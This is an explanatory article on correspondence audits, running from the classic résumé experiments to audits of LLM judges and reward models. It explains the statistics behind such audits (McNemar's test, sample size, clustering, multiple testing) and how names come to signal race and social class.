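# Correspondence audits for detecting bias in LLM judges and reward models

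## What is a correspondence audit, and what are AI judges and reward models?

A correspondence audit is an experiment that sends evaluators written applications or other texts that differ only in a chosen cue, then compares the outcomes. The cue is a detail that signals a group or status, such as a name, pronoun, university or dialect. If names are assigned to applications at random and employers answer more of those signed Emily than those signed Lakisha, the name caused the difference. Social scientists developed the method to study discrimination by employers and landlords. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied it to large language models (LLMs), which now screen job applications, grade other models' answers and produce the scores used to train other models.

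Asking employers about discrimination and comparing workers in employment data are simpler than an audit, but both work badly. Employers who discriminate have good reason not to say so, and some may not know they do it. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, knew of no project since the late 1980s in which employers had plainly admitted to racial discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, point out that employers see far more of an applicant than researchers do. When two workers look alike in the data and one earns less, the employer may have noticed something the data left out.

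### From trained actors to paper

Activists ran the first audits in person in the 1940s and 1950s. According to Gaddis, the earliest published study of any size came from England, where W. W. Daniel's team sent white English, white immigrant and Black applicants to ask for the same jobs, homes and services. Daniel's results, published in 1968, helped bring about a law against racial discrimination in British employment and housing. A year later, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke ran the first correspondence audit. They posted 256 applications for 128 white-collar jobs and took care that even the handwriting did not favour one applicant over the other.

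The in-person form still dominated for decades, especially in the United States. *The Use of Field Experiments for Studies of Employment Discrimination* (Pager, 2007) describes its laborious procedure. Researchers pick pairs of testers of similar age, height, weight, attractiveness and manner, give them equivalent résumés, and drill them to present themselves to employers in the same way. The testers then apply for real jobs, and the researchers count who gets an interview or an offer.

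The economist James Heckman objected that training cannot make two people identical. Pager gives a hypothetical example in which white testers answer questions a fraction of a second faster than Black testers. An employer might think the white testers were sharper, and the audit would record the difference in treatment as racial discrimination. Testers also know what the study is about. In well-known audits by the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, the training included a talk on how pervasive discrimination was. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, repeats the worry that testers who expect a cold reception may provoke one. A small budget makes both problems worse, because one badly matched pair can determine the result of a study that can afford only a few pairs.

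Using written résumés avoids most of these problems. A résumé has no posture or expectations, and researchers control every word of it. They randomly assign a Black or a white name to each copy of the same résumé, so its other contents favour neither group on average. Résumés are also cheap enough to send by the thousand.

Correspondence audits have drawbacks compared with sending testers in person. A résumé can only suggest an applicant's race, whereas an employer can see a tester's. The audits also measure only whether applicants are invited to an interview, not whether they are offered the job or at what wage. And because it would have seemed absurd to mail a résumé for a job as a busboy or labourer, the audits were long limited to office and sales jobs. Online application forms have since removed much of that restriction.

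### Two landmark résumé experiments

Bertrand and Mullainathan ran their experiment in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They took real résumés from job websites, altered them so that they no longer described real people, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool. They usually answered each newspaper advertisement for a sales, administrative, clerical or customer service job with two stronger and two weaker résumés. They randomly chose one résumé of each quality to receive a distinctively African-American name and gave the other two distinctively white names. Each combination of race, sex, city and quality had its own telephone number with a voice mailbox, so the researchers could tell which applicant an employer was calling back.

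They sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%, a callback gap of 3.20 percentage points. White names were therefore about 50% more likely to get a callback. They estimated that a white name increased callbacks as much as about eight additional years of experience. Higher-quality résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

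Most employers in the experiment treated white and African-American applicants the same, mainly because 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks. The evidence of bias comes from the employers who treated them differently. Of all employers, 8.4% favoured the white applicants and 3.5% favoured the African-American applicants.

Eighteen years later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used the design to study which companies discriminate, as well as whether employers do on average. They chose 108 large companies, mostly from the Fortune 500 list, and aimed to sample 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different county. They planned to send every vacancy four pairs of applications, a day or two apart to avoid suspicion. Each pair had one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name. They also randomized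 each applicant's sex, age, schooling and work history. They sent 83,643 applications and counted any attempt by the employer to contact the applicant within 30 days.

Companies contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap is 2.05 percentage points (rounded to 2.1 in the abstract) in the main regression, which adjusts for the other randomised details.

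*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the white–Black gap among human employers as 1.6 points, and so describes GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points as larger. The original study does contain a white–Black difference of 1.6 points, but it is the difference between two regression intercepts, which describes one baseline type of applicant (a man under 40 who lists no associate degree, no clubs and no pronouns) and not the average applicant. It is unclear whether the 2026 paper's figure comes from those intercepts. The published average gap is 2.1 points, about the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's.

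The gaps in the American experiments also differ more in relative terms than in percentage points. The 3.2-point gap in the earlier study is half of a callback rate of 6.45%, while the 2.1-point gap in the later study, where employers answered far more applications, is 9% of a contact rate of 23%. Worldwide, applicants who signal a minority ethnic, racial or national origin receive on average 29% fewer positive responses, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an early study that applied the method to ChatGPT.

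Kline and colleagues added a measure of how much discrimination varied between employers. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but it varied more between companies than the racial gap did, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023), graded 97 of the firms. In its first grading, white applicants' contact rate was an estimated 24% higher than Black applicants' at the worst-graded firms and only 3% higher at the best-graded. As the gender result shows, the average over many evaluators, whether companies or language models, can be zero while individual evaluators discriminate in opposite directions.

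### What the method estimates

Write Y(d, c) for the decision on document d when it carries cue c, with 1 for a positive reply and 0 for none. A correspondence audit estimates the average, over all the documents in the study, of

Y(d, white name) − Y(d, Black name).

"All else equal" means that d is the same in both terms. With human employers, a researcher can observe only one term for each document, because sending the same résumé under two names would reveal the experiment. The field experiments therefore sent comparable résumés and relied on randomization to balance the differences between them. A language model normally retains nothing between queries, so a researcher can submit the same document twice, changing only the cue under test, and observe both terms. The two versions are a matched pair in the strict sense.

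The estimate does not show why employers discriminate. They may dislike a group (taste-based discrimination) or assume that its members are less productive on average (statistical discrimination). Neumark notes that a correspondence audit measures their combined effect, and that US law forbids both. Strictly speaking, the audit measures the effect of the name rather than of race, since a name can suggest other things too.

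Regulators often use another measure, the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate among real applicants divided by that of the most-selected group. A New York City law in force since July 2023 requires employers to publish this ratio for automated hiring tools. Under the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths" rule, a ratio of 80% or lower is a warning sign. Because real applicants may differ in qualifications, the ratio and a correspondence audit can lead to opposite conclusions.

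Suppose a company receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. The screener ignores names and advances everyone who has a certificate the job requires, and no one else. Sixty applicants in group A have the certificate, and 30 in group B do. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, and their ratio is 0.5, far below the warning line. But if a researcher resubmits each of the 200 applications twice, once with a group A name and once with a group B name, no decision changes.

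Now suppose that 60 people in group A and 80 in group B hold the certificate, and that the screener rejects a quarter of the certified applicants who have B names. Sixty people advance from each group, so the ratio is 1. Resubmitting all 200 applications under each kind of name reveals the bias, because 140 advance under A names and 105 under B names.

| Invented screener | Selected from A | Selected from B | Adverse impact ratio | Callback gap in the audit (A minus B) |
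|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores names | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 | 0 points |
| Rejects a quarter of certified applicants with B names | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 | 17.5 points |

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. They then computed adverse impact ratios, which compare selection rates between groups. Black and Hispanic applicants had the advantage when only a 5 counted as selection, white applicants had it when a 4 was enough, and no group clearly had it when a 3 was enough. Even from a clear pattern, the researchers could not have told whether the model was biased or the applicants differed, so they then changed the names and pronouns in the applications.

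The ratio is still useful because a correspondence audit can miss some unequal impact. A screener that is never shown names will pass an audit on names, but it may still apply a pointless requirement that shuts out most of one group. Gaebler and colleagues therefore call the audit a conservative measure of unequal impact.

### How a preference becomes a training signal

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate a text or choose the better of two. The prompt contains instructions, the material to be judged and the required answer format. The screener in Gao and colleagues' experiment was an LLM judge. Its prompt told it to act as a hiring manager, gave it a job posting and a candidate's profile, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as a reply. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, grade essays and code, and produce training material that would otherwise need paid human raters.

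Much of that training material is preference data, or records of which of two responses a person or an AI judge preferred. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. A language model writes two answers, A and B, and a rater picks A. The record holds the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. A training set may contain many thousands of such records.

Comparisons cover only the answers that somebody has compared. To score new text, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. It is usually a language model whose last layer has been rebuilt to output one score instead of the probabilities of the next word. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

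P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The formula works for anything compared in pairs. Economists have used a version of it to rank academic journals, treating citations as votes.

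Training runs the formula backwards. For each record, the reward model scores both answers, and the formula gives the probability of the choice that the rater actually made. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make that choice more probable, by reducing the quantity

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The size of each adjustment depends on how wrong the model was. The push on the score difference is about 0.05 if the model scores the chosen answer 3 points higher than the other, and about 0.95 if it scores it 3 points lower.

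The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its predictions, and a score of 4 is neither good nor bad by itself. The difference r_A − r_B is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. In an audit, if a reward model scores one member of a matched pair 0.2 higher than the other, the formula predicts that raters would choose it 55% of the time, even though the two differ only in the cue.

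The formula also doesn't include the reason for a choice. If raters pick a standard English answer over the same answer in a regional dialect 60% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices will score the standard version about 0.4 higher, just as it would if they had picked that version at the same rate because it was more accurate.

In the last step, developers use the scores to train a policy model, the language model that people will eventually use. The policy model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the model's starting point, because a policy model trained only to maximize the score tends to produce odd text that gets high scores despite reading badly. Developers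 can also skip the separate reward model by having an LLM judge supply the scores or by using a method that trains the policy model directly on the preference data.

### The model in the employer's place

Each of these systems receives a text and returns a verdict, so a correspondence audit can test it. According to *Computer says 'no'*, researchers before 2023 often looked for bias in language models through word association, for instance by having a model complete a sentence about whether a Democrat is male or female. An audit examines a decision instead. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces its name-based design to the résumé experiments, although it studies medical treatment.

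| Setting | In the employer's place | In the résumé's place | In the callback's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field experiment | A company's hiring staff | A fictitious application | A call, e-mail or text message to the applicant |
| Résumé screening by an LLM | The prompted model | A candidate's profile | "Yes", or a rating above a threshold |
| LLM judge of answers or essays | The judge | The text under judgment | A rating, or being chosen over another text |
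| Reward model | The reward model | A prompt with a response | A numerical score |

Audits of AI judges most closely match the original résumé experiments in hiring, where the verdict is still a yes or a no. When an employer calls back neither applicant, researchers can't tell which one was closer to getting an interview. A reward model gives each text a number, so even a slight preference shows up as a difference in scores. A judge that compares texts side by side is further from the original design. An employer could call back both applicants or neither, but a judge that must name a winner has to choose one text even if the two are equally good.

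Bias in a reward model also has different consequences from bias in hiring. A biased employer, human or machine, turns away a particular applicant. When a reward model marks down a dialect, its scores train the policy model to write less of that dialect. This affects everyone who uses the policy model, including people who never submitted anything for judgment.

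## How do matched pairs become an estimate of discrimination?

For a yes-or-no decision, the difference Y(d, white name) − Y(d, Black name) is 1, 0 or −1 for each matched pair, and the callback gap is the average of these differences. It is harder to work out how far chance could have moved that average, which depends on how many pairs there are and how independent they are of one another.

### Four outcomes and one difference

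A pair has four possible outcomes, since an evaluator can treat two copies alike by accepting both or by rejecting both.

| White-named copy | Black-named copy | Number of pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | (concordant) | 0 |
| Yes | No | b | +1 |
| No | Yes | c | −1 |
| No | No | (concordant) | 0 |

The letters b and c are counts of discordant pairs (this c is not the cue in the formula above). With n pairs in total, the white-named success rate is the number of double acceptances plus b, divided by n. The Black-named rate is the number of double acceptances plus c, divided by n. Subtracting one from the other removes the double acceptances and leaves

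gap = (b − c) / n.

In one row of the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo received 24,024 pairs. It advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. It treated both candidates the same in the other 22,628. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

The standard error is a measure of how much this figure would typically vary from one sample of pairs to another. For matched pairs it is

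√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here b + c is 1,396 and (b − c)²/n is about 11, so the standard error is √1,385 divided by 24,024, or about 0.155 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points.

GPT-3.5-turbo accepted roughly 91% of applications. If the researchers had sent the white and Black names to two unrelated sets of 24,024 jobs each, the standard error of the difference in acceptance rates would have been about 0.26 percentage points, because one set could have contained more easy acceptances by chance. Within a matched pair, the job and the qualifications are the same, so they cannot add to the difference.

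McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant pairs. If the name makes no difference on average, a discordant pair is as likely to favour one side as the other, like a fair coin. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 such tosses. A fair coin would land on the white side about 698 times, with a standard deviation of about 19, and the actual count was 953. The test statistic is

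χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 510² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

If the coin were fair, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a credible explanation for a value of 186.3. Gao and colleagues apply a "continuity correction", subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring it, which lowers the result to 185.6. The correction matters only when there are few discordant pairs. With a split of 8 to 2, the uncorrected test gives a p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven if the coin is fair) of 0.06, while an exact coin-tossing calculation gives 0.11, so small audits should use the exact calculation.

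Opposite biases can cancel in the average gap, as they did for gender among large American companies, and McNemar's test cannot detect them either. If employers favour the white name in 10% of pairs and the Black name in another 10%, the gap and χ² are both zero, although one pair in five received unequal treatment. Using b alone, however, can overstate discrimination. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b is 953 pairs, or 4% of the total, but 443 pairs went the other way, which shows that decisions also flip for reasons other than favouring white candidates. An audit should therefore publish both counts and their difference.

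### How many pairs are enough?

Power is the probability that an audit will find a gap of a given size if the gap is really there. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. For paired yes-or-no outcomes, the number of pairs they need depends on the share of pairs that will be discordant, p_d, and the true gap, δ. The online *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987:

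n = [z_(α/2) √p_d + z_β √(p_d − δ²)]² / δ².

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_(α/2) is 1.96, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.84. If 6% of pairs are discordant, about the rate GPT-3.5-turbo produced, and the true gap is 1 percentage point, then p_d is 0.06 and δ is 0.01. The bracketed term is 0.480 + 0.206 = 0.686, and its square is 0.471. Dividing by δ² = 0.0001 shows that the audit needs about 4,700 independent pairs. About 280 of them would be discordant, split roughly 165 to 118.

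The required number of pairs rises steeply as the gap shrinks. A 2-point gap would need about 1,200 pairs, and a half-point gap about 18,800. The number also rises with discordance. If 20% of pairs were discordant instead of 6%, the 1-point gap would need 15,700 pairs, because the extra flips in both directions make the small imbalance between them harder to detect.

Many field experiments are much smaller than this. Mike Vuolo, Christopher Uggen and Sarah Lageson examine the problem in a chapter of Gaddis's *Audit Studies*, using their own audit, which sent a pair of job applicants to each of 300 employers. One applicant in each pair reported a misdemeanour arrest. Sixty employers called both applicants back, 174 called neither, 39 called only the applicant with the clean record, and 27 called only the one with the arrest. The 4-point gap is larger than the racial gap in the big American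 résumé experiments, but McNemar's test gives a χ² of only 2.2 and a p-value of 0.14.

By Connor's formula, an audit needs about 1,080 pairs to have 80% power to detect a true gap of 4 points. With 300 pairs, an audit would detect that gap about 30% of the time, so its failure to reach significance is poor evidence that employers ignored the arrest. The researchers used Black pairs at about half of the employers and white pairs at the rest. They advise treating such halves as separate experiments when planning a sample, which leaves about 150 pairs for each.

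Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson also calculated how many pairs a better-powered audit needs. A 90% chance of detecting a 5-point gap requires 603 pairs if 15% are discordant and 1,035 if 25% are. (They use a slightly different formula, which gives 4,670 pairs in the 1-point example above.) Nobody knows the discordance in advance, so they recommend running a small pilot, filling in the table of four outcomes with high and low guesses, and calculating the sample size for each.

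### One employer or two?

With human evaluators, researchers can send both members of a pair to the same employer or to different employers. The matched design, which sends both to the same employer, is efficient in most hiring audits. Some employers call back nearly every applicant and others call none, and comparing applicants within the same employer keeps this variation from affecting the comparison.

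The advantage of matching depends on how often an employer gives both applicants the same answer. In the arrest audit, 78% of employers did. When Vuolo and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 300 applications from that audit, the estimated effect of an arrest varied about 40% less under the matched design. They also invented a rental market in which 45% of landlords would answer only a single person and 30% only a family. So few of these landlords treated the two alike that sending one inquiry to each landlord gave a more precise estimate than sending matched pairs.

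Their rule of thumb is that matching is likely to be more efficient if more than half of the pairs get the same answer twice, though they warn of exceptions. These arise because decisions often agree by chance when callbacks are rare. If employers call back only 10% of applicants, two unrelated decisions will agree 82% of the time, nearly always on "no". Matching helps only when the decisions in a pair agree more often than unrelated decisions would.

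Practical concerns can outweigh precision in the choice between matched and unmatched designs. An unmatched design needs a separate employer for each application, so an audit of medical schools, for example, would soon run out of schools. Matching also offers some protection if the randomisation goes wrong, because the researcher can still compare two applicants at the same employer. However, an employer who receives two similar applications may notice the similarity.

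In *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*, Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021) argue that their estimates of discrimination by American mortgage lenders shrank because lenders received more than one message from an uncommon minority group. The researchers e-mailed 118 loan officers four times, about a week apart, with two messages from same-gender couples and two from different-gender couples. In the first week, the loan officers answered 71% of different-gender couples and 43% of same-gender couples. In the fourth week, they answered 26% of different-gender couples and 43% of same-gender couples. The estimated gap was 11 percentage points over all four weeks, but 27 points when the researchers kept only the first two rounds and dropped anything sent at or after a second message from a same-gender couple.

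The sample was small, and no loan officer reported having seen through the study. Some may have tired of inquiries that led nowhere. Either suspicion or fatigue would make the later responses a bad guide to how lenders treat real customers. Some researchers accept less precise estimates to avoid this problem. Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik sent each law firm in their audit a single application, even though most firms invited nobody to interview and a matched design would probably have been more efficient.

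### Applicants who change each other's chances

An employer may judge one fictitious applicant by comparison with another, even without suspecting that they are fictitious. Phillips (2017), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities Are Present?*, points out that estimates from matched designs include the effect of these comparisons. Suppose researchers send a vacancy two applications with white names and two with Black names. Each applicant with a Black name then competes against two applicants with white names and one with a Black name, while each applicant with a white name competes against one with a white name and two with Black names. The two groups therefore differ in their competitors as well as in their own names.

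Let β be the effect of a Black name on an applicant's own chance of a callback, and let δ be the size of its effect on another applicant's chance, as a fraction of β. In the matched design, changing one applicant's name from white to Black means changing a competitor's from Black to white. The comparison therefore measures

β − δβ = β(1 − δ).

If a Black name lowers an applicant's result by 5 points and each competing applicant's by 1 point, β is −5, δ is 0.2, and the audit will find a gap of only 4 points.

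The error can go in either direction. An employer with one interview slot may give it to the second applicant because the first looks weaker, which makes δ negative, and the audit overstates discrimination. But if the employer takes one unattractive application as a sign that the whole batch is poor, and advertises again elsewhere, δ is positive and the audit understates discrimination.

Phillips could not measure δ from the names in most audits, because researchers had balanced the names within each vacancy. He instead used details that they had randomised separately for each applicant, such as age, personality or neighbourhood income. Across seven experiments in four countries, giving one applicant a better detail raised the other applicants' callbacks by 31% as much as it raised that applicant's own (confidence interval 13% to 49%). In the published version of the paper, Phillips (2019)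 estimates that adjusting for this spillover increases measured discrimination by 30% on average.

That adjustment assumes that names spill over in the same proportion as the other details, which nobody has established. In a housing experiment that Phillips analysed, the racial gap was 6.7 points when each landlord received a balanced set of names and 3.1 points when the names were drawn independently. The adjustment implies the opposite pattern, but the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. Phillips calculates that directly testing for racial spillovers in housing would take about 100,000 inquiries. There is therefore much better evidence that applicants interact than there is on how much this distorts racial gaps.

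Researchers can avoid the problem by sending one application per vacancy, or by sending several and drawing each name independently, so that an applicant's name is unrelated to the competitors' names. In Phillips's simulations, these designs are the better choice for audits of more than about 100 vacancies, even though they are less precise. The effect on the applicant pool also matters. In their chapter of Gaddis's volume, Joanna Lahey and Ryan Beasley suggest that four résumés of varying quality will probably do no harm at an employer with hundreds of applicants, but that four strong ones in a pool of twenty can distort the result and hurt the company.

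This kind of interference occurs when a language model judges several candidates in one prompt, but not when it judges each application in a fresh query, because that query contains no competing applications.

### Few templates, many copies

An audit with thousands of pairs can still be built from very few documents, because researchers often write a handful of résumé templates and reuse them with different names. Lahey and Beasley discuss this limited-template problem in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*.

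Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 pairs from four templates. One template includes a two-year break from work, which employers excuse for white names but not for Black ones. The other three produce no gap. The average gap then depends on how often the auditor used the template with the break. Another 1,000 pairs from the same templates would measure employers' reactions to these four résumés more precisely, but not their reactions to a fifth. If the auditor also uses certain templates more often for one group, the average gap will mix the effect of the name with the effect of the résumé's contents.

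Lahey and Beasley's Resume Randomizer program assembles each résumé from randomly chosen parts, so that no single work history or phrase dominates the results. The parts still need to resemble what real applicants send, since a gap found among weak résumés may not hold among strong ones. Neumark shows that the chosen level of quality can even create a gap by itself when employers think one group varies more than the other.

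Reused templates are one case of clustering, where groups of observations resemble each other. Pairs sent to the same employer or built from the same job posting also form clusters. The usual formula for the standard error treats every pair as fresh information and so comes out too small. For clusters of equal size, the variance of the estimate is larger by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

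Here m is the number of pairs in a cluster, and ρ is the correlation between the white–Black differences of two pairs from the same cluster. If ρ is 0, clustering does not reduce the effective sample size. If ρ is 1, every pair in a cluster has the same difference, so the whole cluster counts as one observation.

Large clusters can greatly increase the number of pairs an audit needs, even when their members are only slightly alike. With four pairs per job posting and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.3, so the audit that needed 4,700 independent pairs now needs about 6,100. With 100 pairs per template and a ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is 5.95 and the audit needs about 28,000.

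Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job posting, so they checked whether resemblance between those pairs affected the interval. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their list, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap, repeating this 2,000 times. This cluster bootstrap keeps each posting's four pairs together, so it accounts for any resemblance between them. For GPT-3.5-turbo it gave an interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points, the same to two decimal places as the simple formula, so sharing a posting evidently made little difference.

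The check accounts only for clustering by posting. The researchers drew the names from fixed lists, so each name appears in many pairs across many postings. If GPT-3.5-turbo reacted strongly to a few names, resampling the names as well as the postings would show how much the gap depends on them, but resampling the postings alone would not. All 24,024 decisions also came from a single model, which raises the question of what counts as an independent observation.

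### Testing many groups at once

Audits of AI systems are cheap to repeat, so researchers tend to test many models, groups or occupations in one study. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a gap when none exists. If 14 models were all unbiased and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on race, so the threshold for each p-value falls to 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. Ten models had a statistically significant racial gap before the correction, and eight still do after it. The two that are no longer significant are Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041).

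The statistician Sture Holm proposed a less strict procedure in 1979 that gives the same protection against false alarms. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/14, the next with 0.05/13, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Holm's method always yields at least as many significant results as Bonferroni's, and often more. Here it yields the same eight, because the ninth-smallest p-value, 0.019 for Grok-4.1-fast, is above 0.05/6, or 0.0083.

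An auditor who submits each document to a single model under names from six ethnic groups has 15 pairs of groups to compare. Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test, can first check in a single test whether the model treats all six versions alike. The auditor still needs to correct for multiple comparisons before saying which groups differ.

Corrections make small gaps harder to detect, so researchers should allow for them when choosing the sample size. With Bonferroni's threshold for 14 tests, the audit that needed 4,700 pairs to detect a 1-point gap needs about 8,500 pairs for each model. Researchers can also easily understate the number of tests by leaving some out. Gao and colleagues tested 13 models on gender as well as 14 on race, and a reader could reasonably count these as 27 tests instead of two separate sets. The choice changes little in their data, because the gaps that remain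 significant after correction have p-values far below the threshold. When a p-value is closer to the threshold, the conclusion can depend on how the researchers counted, so they should choose the comparisons before they see the results.

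## What does a name on a document tell the reader?

A name is an imperfect stand-in for race or gender. Some readers miss the race the researcher meant to signal, and many infer other things, such as the applicant's social class, age or immigrant background.

### Names in the birth records

Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, used records of more than sixteen million births, covering every child born in California from 1961 to 2000. They measured how distinctive each name was with a "Black name index":

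BNI = 100 × Pr(name | Black) / [Pr(name | Black) + Pr(name | white)].

Here Pr(name | Black) is the share of Black children given the name. A name equally common in both groups has an index of 50, and one four times as common among Black children has an index of 80.

In the 1960s, Black and white parents chose fairly similar names. Within seven years in the early 1970s, the median name of Black girls in segregated neighbourhoods went from twice as common among Black children as among white children to more than twenty times as common. Fryer and Levitt think the Black Power movement best explains this change. In the last years of the data, more than 40% of Black girls received a name that none of the roughly 100,000 white girls born in California the same year had.

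A name like DeShawn also suggests that its bearer was born after 1970, and perhaps in a segregated neighbourhood. Names also became a strong signal of socioeconomic status among Black Californians born in the last two decades of the data.

The probability that a person with a given name is Black depends on the makeup of the population as well as the index. If one child in five is Black and the rest are white, a name with an index of 80 belongs to a Black child only half of the time. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) reports that in New York State, 84% of children named Latoya and 80% of those named Jamal had Black mothers, compared with only 61% of those named Leroy and 56% of those named Keisha. Researchers have used all four names to signal that an applicant is Black.

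Most Black people do not have distinctively Black names. Of the Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012, 18.9% received a name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. An audit that uses distinctive names therefore can't show how an employer treats a Black applicant called Joshua, whose race may not be apparent until the interview.

Fryer and Levitt also compared the later lives of Black women with more and less distinctive names. After adjusting for family background, they found no evidence that the name itself harmed the women. They argue that this fits with the résumé experiments, because an employer who meets an applicant can see the applicant's race and no longer needs the name to infer it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a language model that screens written applications, because the screening involves no meeting.

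### How reliably people read race from names

Gaddis showed 200 first names to 7,881 Americans in an online survey. Each respondent saw twenty names, with or without a surname, and typed the race or ethnicity that each name brought to mind.

| Names shown | Black names read as Black | White names read as white |
|---|---|---|
| Without a surname | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| With a surname typical of the same race | 82.5% | 92.4% |
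| With a surname typical of the other race | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| Quarter of names with the least educated mothers | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Quarter of names with the most educated mothers | 59.5% | 75.7% |

(The last three rows combine all the surname conditions. For white names these include Hispanic surnames, with which only 17.8% of respondents read the name as white.)

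Over 95% of respondents read DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal as Black when the surname was also typical of Black Americans. Fewer than 65% did so for Jasmine, Sade and Lyric.

Misreadings like these make the measured gap smaller. Suppose employers call back applicants they believe to be Black 5 percentage points less often than everyone else. If 90% of employers recognise the Black names, and nobody misreads the white ones, an audit will find a gap of 4.5 points. If only 60% recognise them, it will find a gap of 3 points.

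The choice of names may explain some disagreements between audits. Gaddis describes three audits that tested how employers valued degrees from for-profit colleges, at about the same time and in many of the same cities. One signalled Black applicants by combining generic or white first names with Black surnames, and it found no racial discrimination. The studies also differed in other ways, so the names are only a possible explanation. Fewer than one in five of the 89 name-based audits that Gaddis reviewed had tested beforehand how people perceived the names.

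Researchers can't solve the problem by picking the names that signal race most clearly. Less educated mothers tend to choose those names, so the names also tend to signal a lower social class. In New York, about 92% of the children named DaQuan and about 92% of those named Jabari had Black mothers. But 57% of the Jabaris' mothers had attended college, compared with 13% of the DaQuans'.

Readers infer social class from names when asked to. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys in which 11,530 people judged 1,000 combinations of first names and surnames. On average, respondents thought people with Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with white or Asian names, and ranked people with Hispanic names lower still.

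In one survey, the respondents also learned what degree the person held. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names when both had a high school diploma or both had a state university degree. An Ivy League degree narrowed the difference considerably but did not remove it.

Bertrand and Mullainathan, by contrast, found little evidence that employers in their experiment inferred social class from names. The two results are compatible because Crabtree and colleagues asked people directly about education, income or class, and they caution that a hiring manager reading a résumé may never think about these traits.

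People also perceive names from the same racial group differently. In the pooled results of three of the surveys, respondents' guesses about education for Latonya, Tanisha and Roosevelt differed significantly from the average for Black names, and their guesses for Mary, Robert and Richard differed significantly from the average for white names. An audit that uses only two or three names per group could easily get a different result with different names.

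### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, state the condition that a cue has to meet. Let Z be the version of the cue that a reader sees, 0 or 1, and let B be the reader's beliefs about all the other relevant facts. The two versions are information equivalent if, for every reader,

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0).

In an audit, this means that changing Emily to Lakisha can change what the reader believes about the applicant's race, but not about the applicant's age, family income or schooling. If this condition holds, a researcher can correct for misread names by dividing the gap by the share of readers who read them correctly. In the example above, 3 points divided by 0.6 gives the 5-point effect of believing that the applicant is Black. If the condition fails, part of the gap comes from the other beliefs, and the result no longer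 measures that effect.

Dafoe and colleagues recommend checking the condition with placebo tests, which ask readers about facts that the cue should not change. They told 3,080 Americans about a country that was building nuclear weapons, and described it to some as a democracy and to others as not a democracy. They then asked about ten other features, including the country's wealth, religion and trade. The two groups answered differently on all ten. People who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States, as real democracies often are.

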